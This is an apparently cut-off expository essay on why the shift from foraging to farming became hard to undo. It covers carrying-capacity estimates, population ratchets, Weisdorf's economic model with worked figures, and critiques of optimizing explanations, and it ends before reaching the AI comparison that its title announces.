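# Why farming became hard to reverse, and whether reliance on AI could too

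## What it means to say that farming could not be undone

For most of human history, people were foragers, who lived mainly by hunting, fishing and gathering wild food. Within roughly the last 12,000 years, communities on several continents took up farming and came to live mainly on crops, herded animals or both. Farming then spread to most of the land that suited it. *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* (Svizzero and Tisdell, 2015) notes that foragers still occupied a third of the globe in AD 1500 but made up only 1 per cent of its people, and that by 2000 their share had fallen to 0.001 per cent. Communities rarely went back from farming to foraging. Archaeologists, economists and ecologists have often called the change irreversible, though they do not all mean the same thing by the word.

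### Foraging, farming and the ground between them

The usual dividing line between foraging and farming is control over reproduction. Svizzero and Tisdell adopt a definition under which foragers have no direct control over how the species they eat reproduce, and little or none over where those species live or how they behave. Cultivators gain some of that control by sowing, weeding and tending plants that may still be genetically wild. Domestication is an inherited change in a plant or animal that suits it to human management and often makes it depend on people. Domesticated wheat, for example, keeps its ripe seeds on the ear instead of dropping them as wild wheat does, which makes it easier to harvest but poorly able to sow itself.

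People can cultivate a crop long before it is domesticated. The non-shattering ear took as long as 2,000 to 4,000 years to become fixed in wheat, barley and rice, according to *Let's go fishing* (Ahedo, Zurro and colleagues, 2021). Specialists disagree about how broadly to define "domestication". *Unravelling domestication* (Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues, 2025) describes one proposal that would include rats and body lice, because humans have altered their evolution too. The narrower sense is more useful here because dependence between people and their crops directly affects whether either could go back.

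Farming began independently in many places. The earliest cereals with visible signs of domestication date from about 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, and the oldest well-attested farming is the wheat and barley farming of the Near East. In *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) list six other fairly well-understood centres: northern China, southern China, sub-Saharan Africa, the south-central Andes, central Mexico and the eastern United States. They treat the seven as separate inventions because each had its own distinctive crops, with no early trace of crops from the others, and none seems to have had farming neighbours when it began. In eastern North America, people were growing sunflower, goosefoot, marsh elder and a local squash about 4,000 years before Mexican maize arrived.

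The number of times farming was invented separately depends on how much weight one gives to thin evidence. When Richerson and colleagues wrote, the evidence from highland New Guinea was ditches that might have watered taro, without associated dwelling sites, and the evidence from Amazonia was microscopic plant remains. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* counts at least seven inventions between about 12,000 and 5,000 years ago, and Ahedo and colleagues count at least eleven regions. On either count, whatever made farming hard to leave was probably not an accident of a single place.

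People could grow crops for thousands of years before they depended on farming. In Mesoamerica, they seem to have cultivated squash by 10,000 years ago, some 4,000 years before maize and beans began to support a fully agricultural life. In South Asia, *Dairying and the evolution and consequences of lactase persistence in humans* dates the earliest domestic rice to 9,000 years ago and full dependence on farming to after 4,000 years ago. The archaeologist Bruce Smith called this middle ground between foraging and farming low-level food production, and set its upper limit at the point where domesticated species supply somewhere between 30 and 50 per cent of a year's calories.

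Mixed economies were not always a transitional stage. Ahedo and colleagues analysed 1,290 societies that ethnographers had described, measuring how evenly each relied on hunting, gathering, fishing, herding and crops, and classed a quarter as mixed. The survey cannot show how long these societies had lived this way, so evidence of duration has to come from archaeology. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it hard to believe that farming became irreversible as soon as people planted crops. Pryor (2004), in *From Foraging to Farming*, argues that agriculture was quite compatible with nomadic hunting and gathering, and that the real puzzle is why certain societies sharply increased their dependence on it. Whether farming could be undone is also a question about that dependence.

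### Capacity, ratchets and hysteresis

Four more terms are needed. The carrying capacity of a territory is the largest population that it can feed over the long run with a given way of getting food. Ecologists often write it as K in the logistic equation, which Richerson and colleagues use:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is population density, r is the growth rate when nothing is scarce, and the bracket shrinks towards zero as N approaches K, so growth slows to a stop. Because K is defined for a given way of getting food, the same valley has one K for foragers and another, usually much higher, for farmers. Populations can approach K quickly by archaeological standards. Richerson and colleagues calculate that, with r at 1 per cent a year, a population grows from 1 per cent of K to 99 per cent in about 920 years.

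A ratchet is a process that moves easily in one direction and resists movement back. Hysteresis is a related idea, in which a change persists after the conditions that caused it return to their earlier level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valley's wild food can feed 100 people and 80 live there. A run of dry years cuts the wild harvest, so they plant some plots to make up the difference. If the rain returns while there are still 80 of them, they can abandon the plots and live on wild food again. If it returns after the population has grown to 300, the wild food can still feed only 100, so they cannot give up farming even though the rainfall has recovered.

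Reversion means that a farming population, or its descendants, returns to living mainly by foraging. The many foragers who never farmed did not revert, and neither does a farming village that gathers more acorns in a bad year.

### Three claims inside one word

"Irreversible" can mean that a return to foraging was physically impossible, that it was possible only with consequences nobody would accept, or that people could and sometimes did return but the return did not last. Writers easily confuse these meanings. The economist Weisdorf (2003), in *From Foraging to Farming*, writes that once population has grown it is "impossible to go back to less intensive ways of food procurement". Read literally, that is a claim of physical impossibility, but the argument behind it supports only the weaker claim that the whole population could not go back and stay fed. Some could forage if others left or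 died. Richerson and colleagues point out that famine can bring a population down to a lower carrying capacity even faster than births can raise it to a higher one. Population size alone therefore makes a return terrible but not impossible. A return would be physically impossible only if something else had also been lost, such as the wild species or any workable knowledge of how to live on them.

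A different claim is that people did go back to foraging, but that these returns did not last. Polynesian settlers of Hawaii and New Zealand, for instance, lived substantially by foraging for a few centuries while their numbers grew. This shows that going back was physically possible for them, but it does not refute the claim that such returns were temporary.

Whether farming could be undone also depends on whether one family or a whole community is giving it up. A single family could often return to wild food, because feeding a few more people would make little difference to the supply in a district. If every family did so at once, they could exhaust it. For a whole community, farming is reversible if wild food from its territory, together with whatever it can get by trading or moving, would feed all its members.

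Whether a community can keep foraging after giving up farming also depends on its neighbours. Richerson and colleagues argue that groups using land more productively grow more numerous and displace those using it less productively, a process they call a "competitive ratchet". Farmers might buy foragers out, persuade them to farm or drive them off, and they might also hunt the best game on which their neighbours relied. A community could therefore return to foraging comfortably and still lose its land to farmers a few generations later. This is mainly an argument that such returns do not last in the long run, which can be very long. Foraging persisted in most of western North America and in Australia until Europeans arrived. Richerson and colleagues also accept that local foragers sometimes won, and they describe reversals as "rare".

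The claim that farming could not be undone is strongest for the human species as a whole. Weisdorf cites estimates of about 4.5 million people alive when farming began and 170 million some 8,000 years later. Whatever the exact number of people wild food could have supported, a general return to foraging by then would have meant an enormous loss of life. But this would not have stopped a particular band from leaving its fields. Much of the apparent disagreement over whether farming was a point of no return comes from comparing an observation about one group with a claim about a continent.

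### A reversible step, then a lock

In *Spread of the cycles*, Lenton and Scheffer (2024) propose a two-stage account that allows for both the long-lasting mixed economies and the eventual lock-in. Each stage has a different population threshold.

The argument for the lower threshold comes from economics and compares what one more worker would add by foraging and by farming. While there is empty land to move to, an additional forager brings in about as much as the last one did. Once the land is full, each additional forager adds less, because all of them draw on the same game and nut trees. Early farmers had plenty of land to convert, so each additional farmer kept adding roughly the same amount, even if that amount was modest. Above some population density, an additional worker produces more by farming than by foraging, and people begin to cultivate alongside their foraging. Poorer wild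 harvests or better crops would lower that density, and population growth would carry people past it.

If the population falls or wild food recovers, the extra worker does better foraging again, and the community can give up its gardens. It is still small enough to live on wild food, though its last few workers would produce less than they could by gardening. Lenton and Scheffer describe this shift to farming as reversible and consider it consistent with both known reversions and the varied mixtures of farming and foraging among pre-industrial societies.

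Farming becomes locked in at the higher threshold. It raises the density of edible species on a piece of land and so can support more people than foraging can. Freeman (2016), in *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis*, likewise finds that farmers live on average at much higher densities than foragers. Lenton and Scheffer argue that agriculture "could become irreversibly locked in" if the population grows past the number that the surrounding ecosystem could feed from wild sources. The population may not reach that number until long after the first harvest.

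Several feedbacks could have carried a community from the lower threshold to the higher one. Settled families did not have to carry small children from camp to camp, so they could have more of them. Children could do useful work in fields but rarely in foraging. Larger populations produced more inventors, whose improvements fed more people. Lenton and Scheffer cite an estimated gain of about 0.25 for this last loop, based on comparisons of pre-industrial societies. On the usual definition of gain, that means each round of growth leads to another a quarter as large, so the loop amplifies an initial increase but cannot sustain growth by itself. A larger population also left less food for each person, which worked against all of these feedbacks.

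It is uncertain how soon communities crossed the higher threshold. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* reports that early farmers in the Fertile Crescent, the arc of the Near East where farming began, grew in number at about the same rate as foragers in western North America until fairly deep into the Holocene, the warm period that began about 11,700 years ago. This is evidence against the idea that a population explosion trapped the first farmers within a few generations. But it doesn't establish when lock-in happened, because a slowly growing population can still outgrow its supply of wild food.

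The two-stage account is best treated as a clear hypothesis. Lenton and Scheffer gathered existing proposals into diagrams of cause and effect, and they say that the data and models needed to test rival explanations are often scarce. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion*, a modelling paper about an earlier transition, suggests that the threshold may lie elsewhere, and that farming might have been sustainable only above a critical level of population or knowledge. If so, small groups would have been liable to slip back out of farming whether they wished to or not, and the first stage would have been less a free choice between two options than an unstable state.

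### Where the ratchet came from

Lenton and Scheffer credit the population ratchet to a review that Weisdorf published in 2005, but the idea is at least a little older. It already appears in the working-paper version of that review, dated November 2003. Weisdorf puts "ratchet effect" in quotation marks there without naming an originator, which suggests the phrase was already in use. Richerson and colleagues had published their competitive ratchet in 2001. Both ideas have roots in the work of the economist Ester Boserup, who argued in 1965 that growing populations drove people to work land more intensively. As Weisdorf reports it, though, her argument explains why people took up more intensive farming but not why they couldn't go back.

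The word "ratchet" covers different mechanisms. Weisdorf's ratchet works within a territory, through the number of people to feed, and would hold even if the farmers had no neighbours. This is true whether population growth caused farming or farming caused population growth, which Weisdorf calls a "chicken-and-egg issue", because there are more people to feed in either case. The competitive ratchet works between groups. Lenton and Scheffer also use the term for knowledge, where each generation builds on the techniques of the last until the whole becomes hard to undo.

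### Five barriers to going back

Population growth is only one of the mechanisms that could have prevented a return to foraging. A farming community could outgrow the wild food nearby, so that giving up farming meant hunger, emigration or a smaller population. Its members could lose the skills of foraging, or never learn them, because crops and herds now supplied what those skills once had. Clearing and grazing could leave fewer wild plants and animals to return to, while domestication produced species that needed human care. Work put into terraces, ditches, manured soil and breeding herds was worth little to anyone who abandoned it. It also tied farmers to one place, whereas foragers can respond to local changes by moving, as Bogucki (1999) observes in *Early Agricultural Societies*. Stored harvests made possible forms of property and authority that gave some people a reason to keep others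 farming and the means to do it.

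## More people than wild food could feed

A farming community had outgrown its wild food if its population exceeded its territory's foraging capacity, the number of people the land could support on wild food alone. Nobody counted foragers before farming began, so researchers estimate this capacity from the foraging societies that ethnographers described over the past two centuries or so.

### Estimating foraging capacity

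Researchers usually start with net primary productivity, the amount of new plant matter that land produces in a year. All wild food on land comes from this plant matter, directly or through animals that eat plants. Researchers match the recorded population density of each foraging group with the productivity of its territory and fit a curve. They can then estimate a density for any place whose climate they know, and multiply it by the area to get a population.

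In *Life on the edge*, Blinkhorn, Timbrell and colleagues (2026) estimated how many people wild food could have fed on Malta, where foragers lived between about 8,500 and 7,500 years ago. They calculated plant growth from a reconstruction of past climate, converted it into people per square kilometre and totalled the people across the land then above the sea. One of their two main versions gave about 144 to 170 people, and the other gave 90 to 106. The estimates dropped substantially when they kept only groups that got less than a quarter of their food from fishing and other aquatic sources.

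Even the higher number is probably too small for an isolated population to last. Foragers seem to need a wider network of several hundred people, perhaps more than 1,000, so Blinkhorn and colleagues conclude that Malta's foragers must have kept making sea crossings of 80 km or more. If a farming population on a small island shrank to the number that wild food could feed, it might still not last without contact with people elsewhere.

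Estimates of the world's hunter-gatherer population vary by a factor of about three. *Reconstructing the biogeography of a hunter-gatherer planet using machine-learning* gives the lowest, 6.1 million people, give or take 2 million, most of them in the tropics and near coasts. It used a model trained on the population densities of ethnographically recorded foragers and the climate, environment and geography of the places where they lived to estimate densities elsewhere. The paper treats the total as an upper bound for prehistory because the ethnographic sample probably includes the largest and densest foraging societies ever. The model has no separate inputs for techniques such as fishing and food storage, so these affect the total only through the densities of the groups that practised them.

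Statistical models based on a few chosen causes give an estimate of 10 to 12 million people. Tallavaara, Eronen and Luoto (2017), in *Productivity, biodiversity, and pathogens influence the global hunter-gatherer population density*, used plant productivity, biodiversity and the burden of disease. Productivity alone was not enough because, as Tallavaara explains in *Ecological drivers of hunter-gatherer abundance*, density rises with plant growth only up to about 1,400 grams per square metre a year, which is typical of temperate and subtropical climates. It then falls in the lusher tropics, where disease seems to hold numbers down.

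In a strict test included in the accompanying code, *Tallavaara Data analyses*, the team predicted the population density of each of 300 groups using only groups more than 500 km away. The predictions accounted for about 46 per cent of the variation, which is respectable for a model with three inputs, but the estimate for any one valley could still be far off. None of the inputs measures fish, so a river full of salmon would not raise the estimate for its banks.

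The highest of these estimates, 17 million, comes from a simulation by Eric Galbraith and his colleagues, described in McGill University's *Diet restricted size of hunter-gatherer societies* (2021). It models people hunting and gathering across a realistic map of the world's vegetation. Each day they divide their time between plants and animals according to what is available. Their body fat rises or falls with what they eat, and determines how many children are born and how many people starve. The population settles where births and deaths balance.

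This model leaves out fishing, stored food and animals smaller than about 5 to 10 kg, which would tend to make its total too low. But the team tuned it to recent foragers, who often had better tools than ancient foragers and sometimes got food from farming neighbours, which would make the total too high for prehistory. Much of the gap between this estimate and the 10 to 12 million comes from Africa and southern Asia, where disease lowers Tallavaara and colleagues' numbers but isn't included in this model.

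A factor of three may understate the uncertainty. *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* gives a maximum of 6.3 to 6.5 million people for Ice Age Australia and New Guinea, about as many as the machine-learning estimate for the entire world. The high number depends largely on the shape of the curve linking plant growth to population, which the researchers had no direct data to determine. A more familiar worry is that all the estimates are too low because ethnographers met foragers only on poor land that farmers did not want. In *Do modern hunter-gatherers live in marginal habitats?*, Cunningham, Worthington and colleagues found that recorded foragers did not live on significantly less productive land than other people, so this bias is probably smaller than it sounds.

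### The leanest season sets the limit

An annual total of wild food can overstate how many people a place can support. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a valley can feed 1,000 people for nine months and 300 during the three months of winter. Averaged over the year, there is food for 825 people, but if nobody can store any of it, the valley can support only 300 year-round.

Galbraith's team found this bottleneck across much of the world. Where winters or dry seasons are long, edible plants run out and people have to live on game until the plants grow back. Little plant growth ends up as meat, because animals eat only a small part of what grows and use most of that to stay alive. In the simulation, regions where people lived mainly by gathering had about twice the plant growth of regions where they relied heavily on hunting, but nearly five times the population density (0.19 people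 per square kilometre against 0.04).

The team also ran versions of the model in which people could only gather or only hunt. Gatherers survived only where the growing season lasted more than about 180 days, but in those places there were 9.5 times as many gatherers as there were hunters in the hunting-only version.

Ethnographic records of foragers fit this account. Across the recorded groups, the share of food from hunting predicted population density better than plant productivity did. *Sustainable human population density in Western Europe* fits separate curves for gatherers and hunters. In its equations, doubling plant productivity goes with about 3.6 times the population density among gatherers but only 1.9 times among hunters.

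Earlier researchers explained the correlation differently. They assumed that crowding came first and led foragers to move less, store more and turn to plants. The simulation shows that energy and seasons are enough to produce the pattern, which is a simpler explanation, but it does not rule out that crowding also had some influence on how foragers lived. The lean season is not always winter. *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* finds that the scarcest resource capped forager numbers, and that which resource was scarcest varied with region and climate.

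Because of this bottleneck, a good summer of foraging is weak evidence that farmers could give up farming. A village might live comfortably on wild food from May to October and still need its grain in February. Storing wild food would help, as it did for foragers who dried fish or kept nuts, which is one reason to treat estimates that exclude storage as too low for some places.

### How many more people farming fed

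Burger, Weinberger and Marquet (2017), in *Extra-metabolic energy use and the rise in human hyper-density*, found that foragers lived at population densities below the average for a mammal of human size. Farmers lived much more densely, but how much more depends on the area measured.

The first farmers of central Europe, known to archaeologists as the Linear Pottery culture (LBK), lived in villages surrounded by large areas of forest. *Productivity of pre-modern agriculture in the Cucuteni-Trypillia area* (2015) cites estimates that around 5250 to 5050 BC the land near an LBK settlement could support 8.5 people per square kilometre, but the wider region only 0.6. The local figure is about 45 times the simulated average of 0.19 for gathering regions, and the regional figure about three times. The comparison is rough, since 0.19 is a worldwide average rather than an estimate for central Europe.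 Still, it suggests that early farmers who could spread out into the surrounding forest had a much better chance of living on wild food than the density near their villages implies.

Other sources give larger gaps. *The ancient cline of haplogroup K implies that the Neolithic transition*, a study of how farming spread into Europe, uses ethnographic data to set the maximum density of farmers at 20 times that of foragers. *Tracing long-term demographic changes* estimates that the Near East had about 1.7 people per square kilometre in 6500 BC and 34 in 3000 BC, counting both farmers and foragers. If those figures are even roughly right, the region as a whole had probably outgrown its wild food by 6500 BC.

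Good farmland was often good foraging land too. *The global ecology of human population density* reports that foragers, subsistence farmers and industrial societies all reach their highest densities in similar environments, which are productive and have a moderate number of species and not too much disease. So the wild food that would have made it easiest to return to foraging tended to grow where there were the most farmers.

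The world as a whole passed its foraging capacity later than the Near East did. Weisdorf puts the world's population at 4.5 million when farming began and 170 million some 8,000 years later. At an even rate of growth, it would have reached 6 million after about 600 years, 10 million after about 1,800 and 17 million after about 2,900. But growth was uneven, and *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* describes a long, slow start followed by a steep rise, with farming's explosive effect hard to detect before the middle Holocene. That pushes the dates later, and 5000 to 2500 BC seems a reasonable guess for when the world passed most of these estimates. By then people had been farming in the Near East for several thousand years.

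### A district with twice too many people

If a district of 1,000 people had enough wild food for only 500, it would lack half the food it needed on the day farming stopped. Recorded foragers in eight groups used about 2,480 kilocalories per person per day. At that rate, the district would need 2.48 million kilocalories a day and fall short by 1.24 million, equivalent to roughly 350 kg of grain. Sharing the wild food equally would give each person 1,240 kilocalories a day, far too little for an adult to live on for long.

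If the district's granary held a year's food for everyone, it could cover the shortfall for two years. After that, 500 people would have to leave or starve. The number could be higher, because hungry people would overhunt and overpick in the meantime, reducing what the land could provide later. Leaving would help only if another place had food to spare.

The district could also shrink without famine, through fewer births. At a decline of 1 per cent a year, a population halves in about 70 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 69). During that time people would have to go on farming, though less and less:

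| Years since the decline began | People | Share of food that must still come from farming |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 | 904 | 45% |
| 30 | 740 | 32% |
| 50 | 605 | 17% |
| 69 | 500 | none |

Nobody starves on this path, but it is slow. For two and a half generations of about 27 years each, only around three children could survive to adulthood for every two couples. Most of the people who began the decline would die before it ended. Populations also tend towards a Malthusian equilibrium, growing until each person has just enough to replace themselves. The decline would run against this tendency, because each drop in population would leave more food per person and make larger families easier to raise.

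### The same division for today's world

About 8 billion people are alive today, and the estimates of 6 to 17 million imply that wild food could feed between one in 1,300 and one in 470 of them. Even the higher estimate is generous, because the simulation behind it assumed very little cropland. The disagreement among researchers matters a good deal for Neolithic Europe but makes almost no difference for today's population.

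The title of Do the Math's essay *8 Billion Will Die!* (2025) is one of the objections its writer hears most often to his view that humans might be better off as small bands of foragers. He replies, in the version that Resilience (2025) republished, that population can fall through ordinary deaths and low fertility, without any premature deaths. He points out that roughly 70 per cent of people already live in countries with below-replacement fertility.

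The arithmetic is correct, and this is the district's slow path on a larger scale. But at 1 per cent a year, the world's population would take about 610 years to fall from 8 billion to 17 million, and about 710 to reach 6 million. Fertility below replacement today is weak evidence that it would stay there for six or seven centuries, and farming would have to continue for nearly all of that time. Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2022) see "no possibility" of solving humanity's present predicament by returning to foraging, and these figures support that view on any timescale relevant to people now living.

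### Moving limits and falling populations

Foraging capacity varies, although the argument so far treats it as a fixed number. *How many people can the Earth support?* criticises extending the concept of carrying capacity from deer herds to humans, because people choose what to eat and how to produce it. Foragers made such choices too. On North America's Northwest Coast, people who caught and stored salmon lived in large permanent villages without farming. A community on such a coast could have been far larger than an inland one and still been able to live on wild food.

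Climate also changes how many people wild food can feed. In Blinkhorn and colleagues' reconstruction, Sicily and Malta formed a single island that could have fed at most about 13,700 foragers between 17,100 and 14,900 years ago. By 14,500 years ago, during a warm spell, that maximum had risen to about 15,800, even though the sea was covering some of the land. A farming population could therefore become too large to live on wild food even if it hadn't grown, because the climate had worsened, and could be able to live on it again once conditions improved.

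New techniques have tended to raise the number of people the land can feed, and the anthropologist James Wood built a ratchet model around this. A population grows until food is short, which gives people a reason to adopt a more productive system. The new system feeds more people, so the population grows until food is short again. Wood's example is rice. Farmers start by clearing a plot, using it and letting it rest. They then shorten the rest periods, later build walls and settle who holds which plot, and finally turn the plots into flooded paddies. Each step builds on the one before and tends to add less. After the later steps, a community therefore has many more people to feed and fewer ways to change how it feeds them.

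Richerson and colleagues proposed a different model in 2009, in which innovation arrives at a fairly steady pace and population keeps up with it, without a crisis before each advance. In both models, population soon grows to the limit that a new technique allows, which is what matters most for the question of going back. The models differ on whether that growth comes in steps or is more or less continuous.

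Archaeologists have looked for those steps among the foragers of central Texas, using 1,700 radiocarbon dates as a rough index of population over the past 12,500 years. They found three long waves of growth. In each, the population rose above the curve predicted by the logistic equation, in which growth levels off smoothly, and then fell back. The first two falls took it below the expected range, while the third was milder. The proposed explanation is that, near the limit, people worked harder to get the foods they already knew, which postponed the shortage and let the population overshoot what the land could sustain.

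Evidence of what people ate fits this fairly well. People in central Texas baked bulbs and roots in ovens of heated stones, which takes a lot of work for the food it yields. Dated ovens became more common as each wave approached its peak, and less common afterwards. Chemical traces in human bones from the second wave indicate a strong shift towards plants as the population rose, then a small shift back towards meat after it had fallen. From one wave to the next, though, the ovens became more numerous and larger on average. So people baked less this way when there were fewer of them, but they did not give up the technique.

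The radiocarbon evidence is limited because the dates reflect where archaeologists have dug and what has survived, as well as how many people there were. But overshoot is not surprising. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers* describes several simulations in which foragers repeatedly deplete their food, decline and recover.

Farming populations sometimes fell too. Neolithic Britain lost much of its population after farming arrived. For part of northern China's Central Plains, *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* reports apparent declines from about 5400 to 4400 BC and from about 2800 to 2300 BC, again based on radiocarbon dates. Neither decline ended farming there, and rapid growth followed the first.

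The more a population had grown, the further it had to fall before wild food could feed it again. On the rough regional figures for early central Europe, a loss of two-thirds would have been enough. Where farmers outnumbered the foragers the land could support by 20 to 1, the loss would have had to be 95 per cent. Once a population had fallen far enough, its size no longer prevented a return to foraging, so a community that still kept its fields must have had some other reason to do so.

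## Models of why a return to foraging fails

A community that has outgrown its wild food cannot all go back to foraging at once. This doesn't explain why its population would stay so high, what would happen to a few families who left to forage on their own, or whether people would return to wild plants that became plentiful again. Three models address these questions, and "no return" means something different in each. In an economic model, people at their present numbers would go short of food if they gave up farming. In a set of equations for neighbouring populations, a small foraging group loses members to farming faster than births replace them. In a computer simulation, farmers keep cultivating even when they could live on wild plants again.

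### Weisdorf's trap

*Why did the First Farmers Toil?* (Weisdorf, 2008) tries to explain why people took up farming if it meant more work. Anthropologists who timed the work of recent foragers had found that they worked surprisingly little. At Dobe in southern Africa, Richard Lee recorded adults working only 12 to 19 hours a week. If ancient foragers lived similarly, the first farmers probably worked longer than their ancestors for much the same living.

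In the model, a community of L people gets food by foraging, farming or both, and shares it equally. The total output of either activity is

Y = B(lL)^α

Here l is the number of hours each person spends on the activity. B is its productivity, which rises with better knowledge or a better climate. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so doubling the hours worked on a fixed area of land less than doubles the food.

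Work also uses up food. Someone who works l hours needs βl + R calories, where β is the number of extra calories burned per hour of work and R is the number the body needs at rest. The surplus is what remains of a person's share of food after that, and it feeds children. The larger the surplus, the more children survive. When the surplus equals δ, in Weisdorf's notation, each adult raises exactly one surviving child and the population holds steady.

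That steady state is the model's Malthusian equilibrium, and the population returns to it after a disturbance. If disease killed a tenth of the community, the survivors would have more land each, eat better and raise more children until the population recovered. If migrants arrived, the opposite would happen.

Unlike foragers, farmers have to prepare the ground, plant, weed and guard the crop before they harvest anything. Weisdorf represents this work as a fixed amount of labour, λ, that each person must do whether the harvest is large or small.

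### A worked case

Suppose α is one half and both activities have a productivity of 200. Each person needs 100 units of food to cover the body at rest and the surplus for one child, plus whatever work uses up. The fixed cost of farming is a quarter of those 100 units, or 25. Weisdorf measures this cost in hours but subtracts it as calories, so the example assumes that an hour of work uses one unit of food.

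People work at each activity until another hour would use as much food as it brings in. With these numbers, that is 10,000/L hours. Those hours produce 20,000/L units of food per person and use up half of it, leaving 10,000/L. If the community only forages, its population is steady when 10,000/L equals 100, so there are 100 people. If it also farms, farming leaves another 10,000/L, less the fixed cost of 25. The population is then steady when 20,000/L − 25 equals 100, so there are 160 people.

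| Per person, except the first row | Foraging only | Foraging and farming | Farming stops, population unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the community | 100 | 160 | 160 |
| Hours of work | 100 | 150 | 62.5 |
| Food produced | 200 | 250 | 125 |
| Food used up by work | 100 | 150 | 62.5 |
| Food left for rest and children | 100 | 100 | 62.5 |

The first farmers each have a surplus of 175 units instead of 100, while there are still only 100 people. They raise more children, and the gain shrinks as the land fills up. In the end there are 60 per cent more people, each working 50 per cent longer for no more surplus than the foragers had.

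If those 160 people stopped farming, foraging would supply 62.5 per cent of what they need beyond the energy used in working. Longer hours would not help, because someone who foraged for 150 hours would bring in about 194 units and use up 150 of them, leaving 44. How bad this would be depends on how much of the 100 units each person needs goes to the body at rest and how much to raising children, which the model does not specify. If the body at rest needs 70, people could not keep themselves alive for long. If it needs 50, adults could live, but they would have only 12.5 units left for raising children, and one surviving child takes 50.

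Better farming makes the shortfall worse. If farming became twice as productive, the population would settle at 400, and foraging alone would supply only a quarter of what each person needs. Farmers would still work the same hours. In Weisdorf's equations, their hours depend on their bodily needs and the fixed cost, not on how much the land yields, because population growth cancels out every gain in productivity.

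### How firmly the trap holds

The community could still return to foraging slowly. With 62.5 units each, people would raise too few children to replace themselves, and the population would fall until 100 people were living on wild food alone. A decline of 1 per cent a year would take about 47 years to reach that point.

But Weisdorf assumes that people want as many surviving children as they can feed, and at every stage of the population's decline a family could feed more by planting again. The incentive to farm would also grow as the community shrank, because each person would have more land while the fixed cost stayed the same. After that cost, farming adds 37.5 units per person in a community of 160 people and 75 in a community of 100.

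A lasting return to foraging would therefore require farming to become less productive. For 100 foragers, planting is not worth its fixed cost if farming is at most half as productive as foraging. If exhausted soil or crop disease made farming that unproductive for the community of 160, its members would abandon the fields and return to foraging, and their number would fall to 100.

Weisdorf calls farming an "irreversible trap", but his equations support this only for a community that is already large and can still farm productively. In his model, the productivity of farming and foraging determines the population's eventual size, whatever happened before, so there is no hysteresis. If farming became as unproductive as it once was, the community would eventually return to foraging, though this would take generations and involve many deaths or far fewer births.

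The trap also depends on nobody limiting the size of their family. Weisdorf compares it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Each family gains by raising another child, but everyone then has to work longer. A community that held its population at 100 could farm and keep the extra food, or stop farming whenever it liked.

The 2008 model contradicts the two-stage account of Lenton and Scheffer on the effect of crowding. In their account, crowding pushes people into farming, and a fall in population lets them give it up again. In the model, crowding makes farming less worthwhile, because more people on the same land lower the returns from both farming and foraging while the fixed cost stays the same. Weisdorf concludes that population pressure or a worsening climate could have driven foragers to farm only if they had already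 been turning down a chance to do so.

The accounts differ because they rest on different assumptions about land. Lenton and Scheffer assume that early farmers had plenty of land to convert, so each additional farmer added as much food as the one before. This assumption seems reasonable for the first gardens, but much less so for a settled valley a thousand years later. The two probable population declines on China's Central Plains, neither of which ended farming there, fit the 2008 model better. They are weak evidence, though, because people could have kept farming for many other reasons.

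### Whether people choose this way

Tisdell and Svizzero (2017), in *Optimization Theories of the Transition from Foraging to Agriculture*, object to explaining the shift to farming by assuming that people choose whatever yields most. They criticize Weisdorf's 2005 model, and the 2008 version already addresses some of their objections. The 2005 model took population as given and fixed the amount each person worked, whereas the 2008 version explains both. They also point out that foragers usually shared their food, so a band might judge a way of life by the average amount each person got rather than by what one more worker would add. The 2008 model includes equal sharing, but each person in it still decides whether the gain from an extra hour of work is worth the effort.

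Other objections apply to both versions. Tisdell and Svizzero think that many communities were satisficers, who looked for something better only when they had less than they considered enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a band regards 10 baskets of food per person as enough. Foraging brings in 12, and adding some gardens would raise that to 14. A band that maximised its food would plant, but this one doesn't, because 12 is enough. It looks for alternatives only when population growth has pushed the foraging harvest below 10 baskets per person, and even then it might settle for less.

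By the same reasoning, a farming village with enough to eat would not bother to find out whether the wild harvest had recovered, so it might keep farming after foraging had become the better choice. But if the village did shrink and return to wild food, it might stay there. In the worked case, 100 foragers each have enough for themselves and one surviving child, and they go back to planting only because they want larger families. Satisficers might keep foraging, so Weisdorf's trap is weaker if people were often satisficers.

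Some choices also could not be made gradually. A band that moved over a large territory could not easily leave a few members behind to tend a garden, because those members would be cut off from most of the wild food and have little to fall back on if the crop failed. A very small settlement might also be unable to sustain its population or defend itself against raiders. Tisdell and Svizzero describe these as obstacles to taking up farming, but a few families leaving a village to forage would have faced much the same ones.

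People also could not easily know what the alternative would yield. Foragers had to learn about farming by trying it, which took effort and carried some risk. Custom also made switching harder. A person's work could be so much a part of their identity that changing it was unthinkable in normal times, and leaders might resist a change that threatened their position.

The Mikea of south-western Madagascar, who forage and also grow crops, provide some evidence that people in similar circumstances choose differently. When plans for a national park began to end their slash-and-burn maize farming, the anthropologist Bram Tucker asked 81 adults what they would do instead. Manioc, which takes more labour, was the choice of 41, while 37, nearly half, planned to specialise in foraging and fishing and 3 in market work. Tisdell and Svizzero cite this as evidence that people who place less value on future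 rewards are less inclined to farm. However, Tucker recorded plans rather than outcomes, and the households may have differed in land or labour.

Defenders of optimizing models answer that communities which chose badly would have lost out to those that chose well, so the survivors look like optimizers whatever they were thinking. Tisdell and Svizzero reply that survival also depends on chance. Even if the defenders are right, they are now explaining farming's persistence by the competitive ratchet of Richerson and colleagues, which does not require families to have calculated anything.

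The critique exposes doubtful assumptions but is less successful at replacing them. Almost any history fits a satisficing model if researchers can choose afterwards what a community considered enough, and no one can ask Neolithic villagers what that was. Tisdell and Svizzero acknowledge that claims about prehistoric motives are hard to test. They also note that the 2005 model could explain why some communities gave up farming and returned to foraging, and that no one has tested it.

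### A small foraging group among farmers

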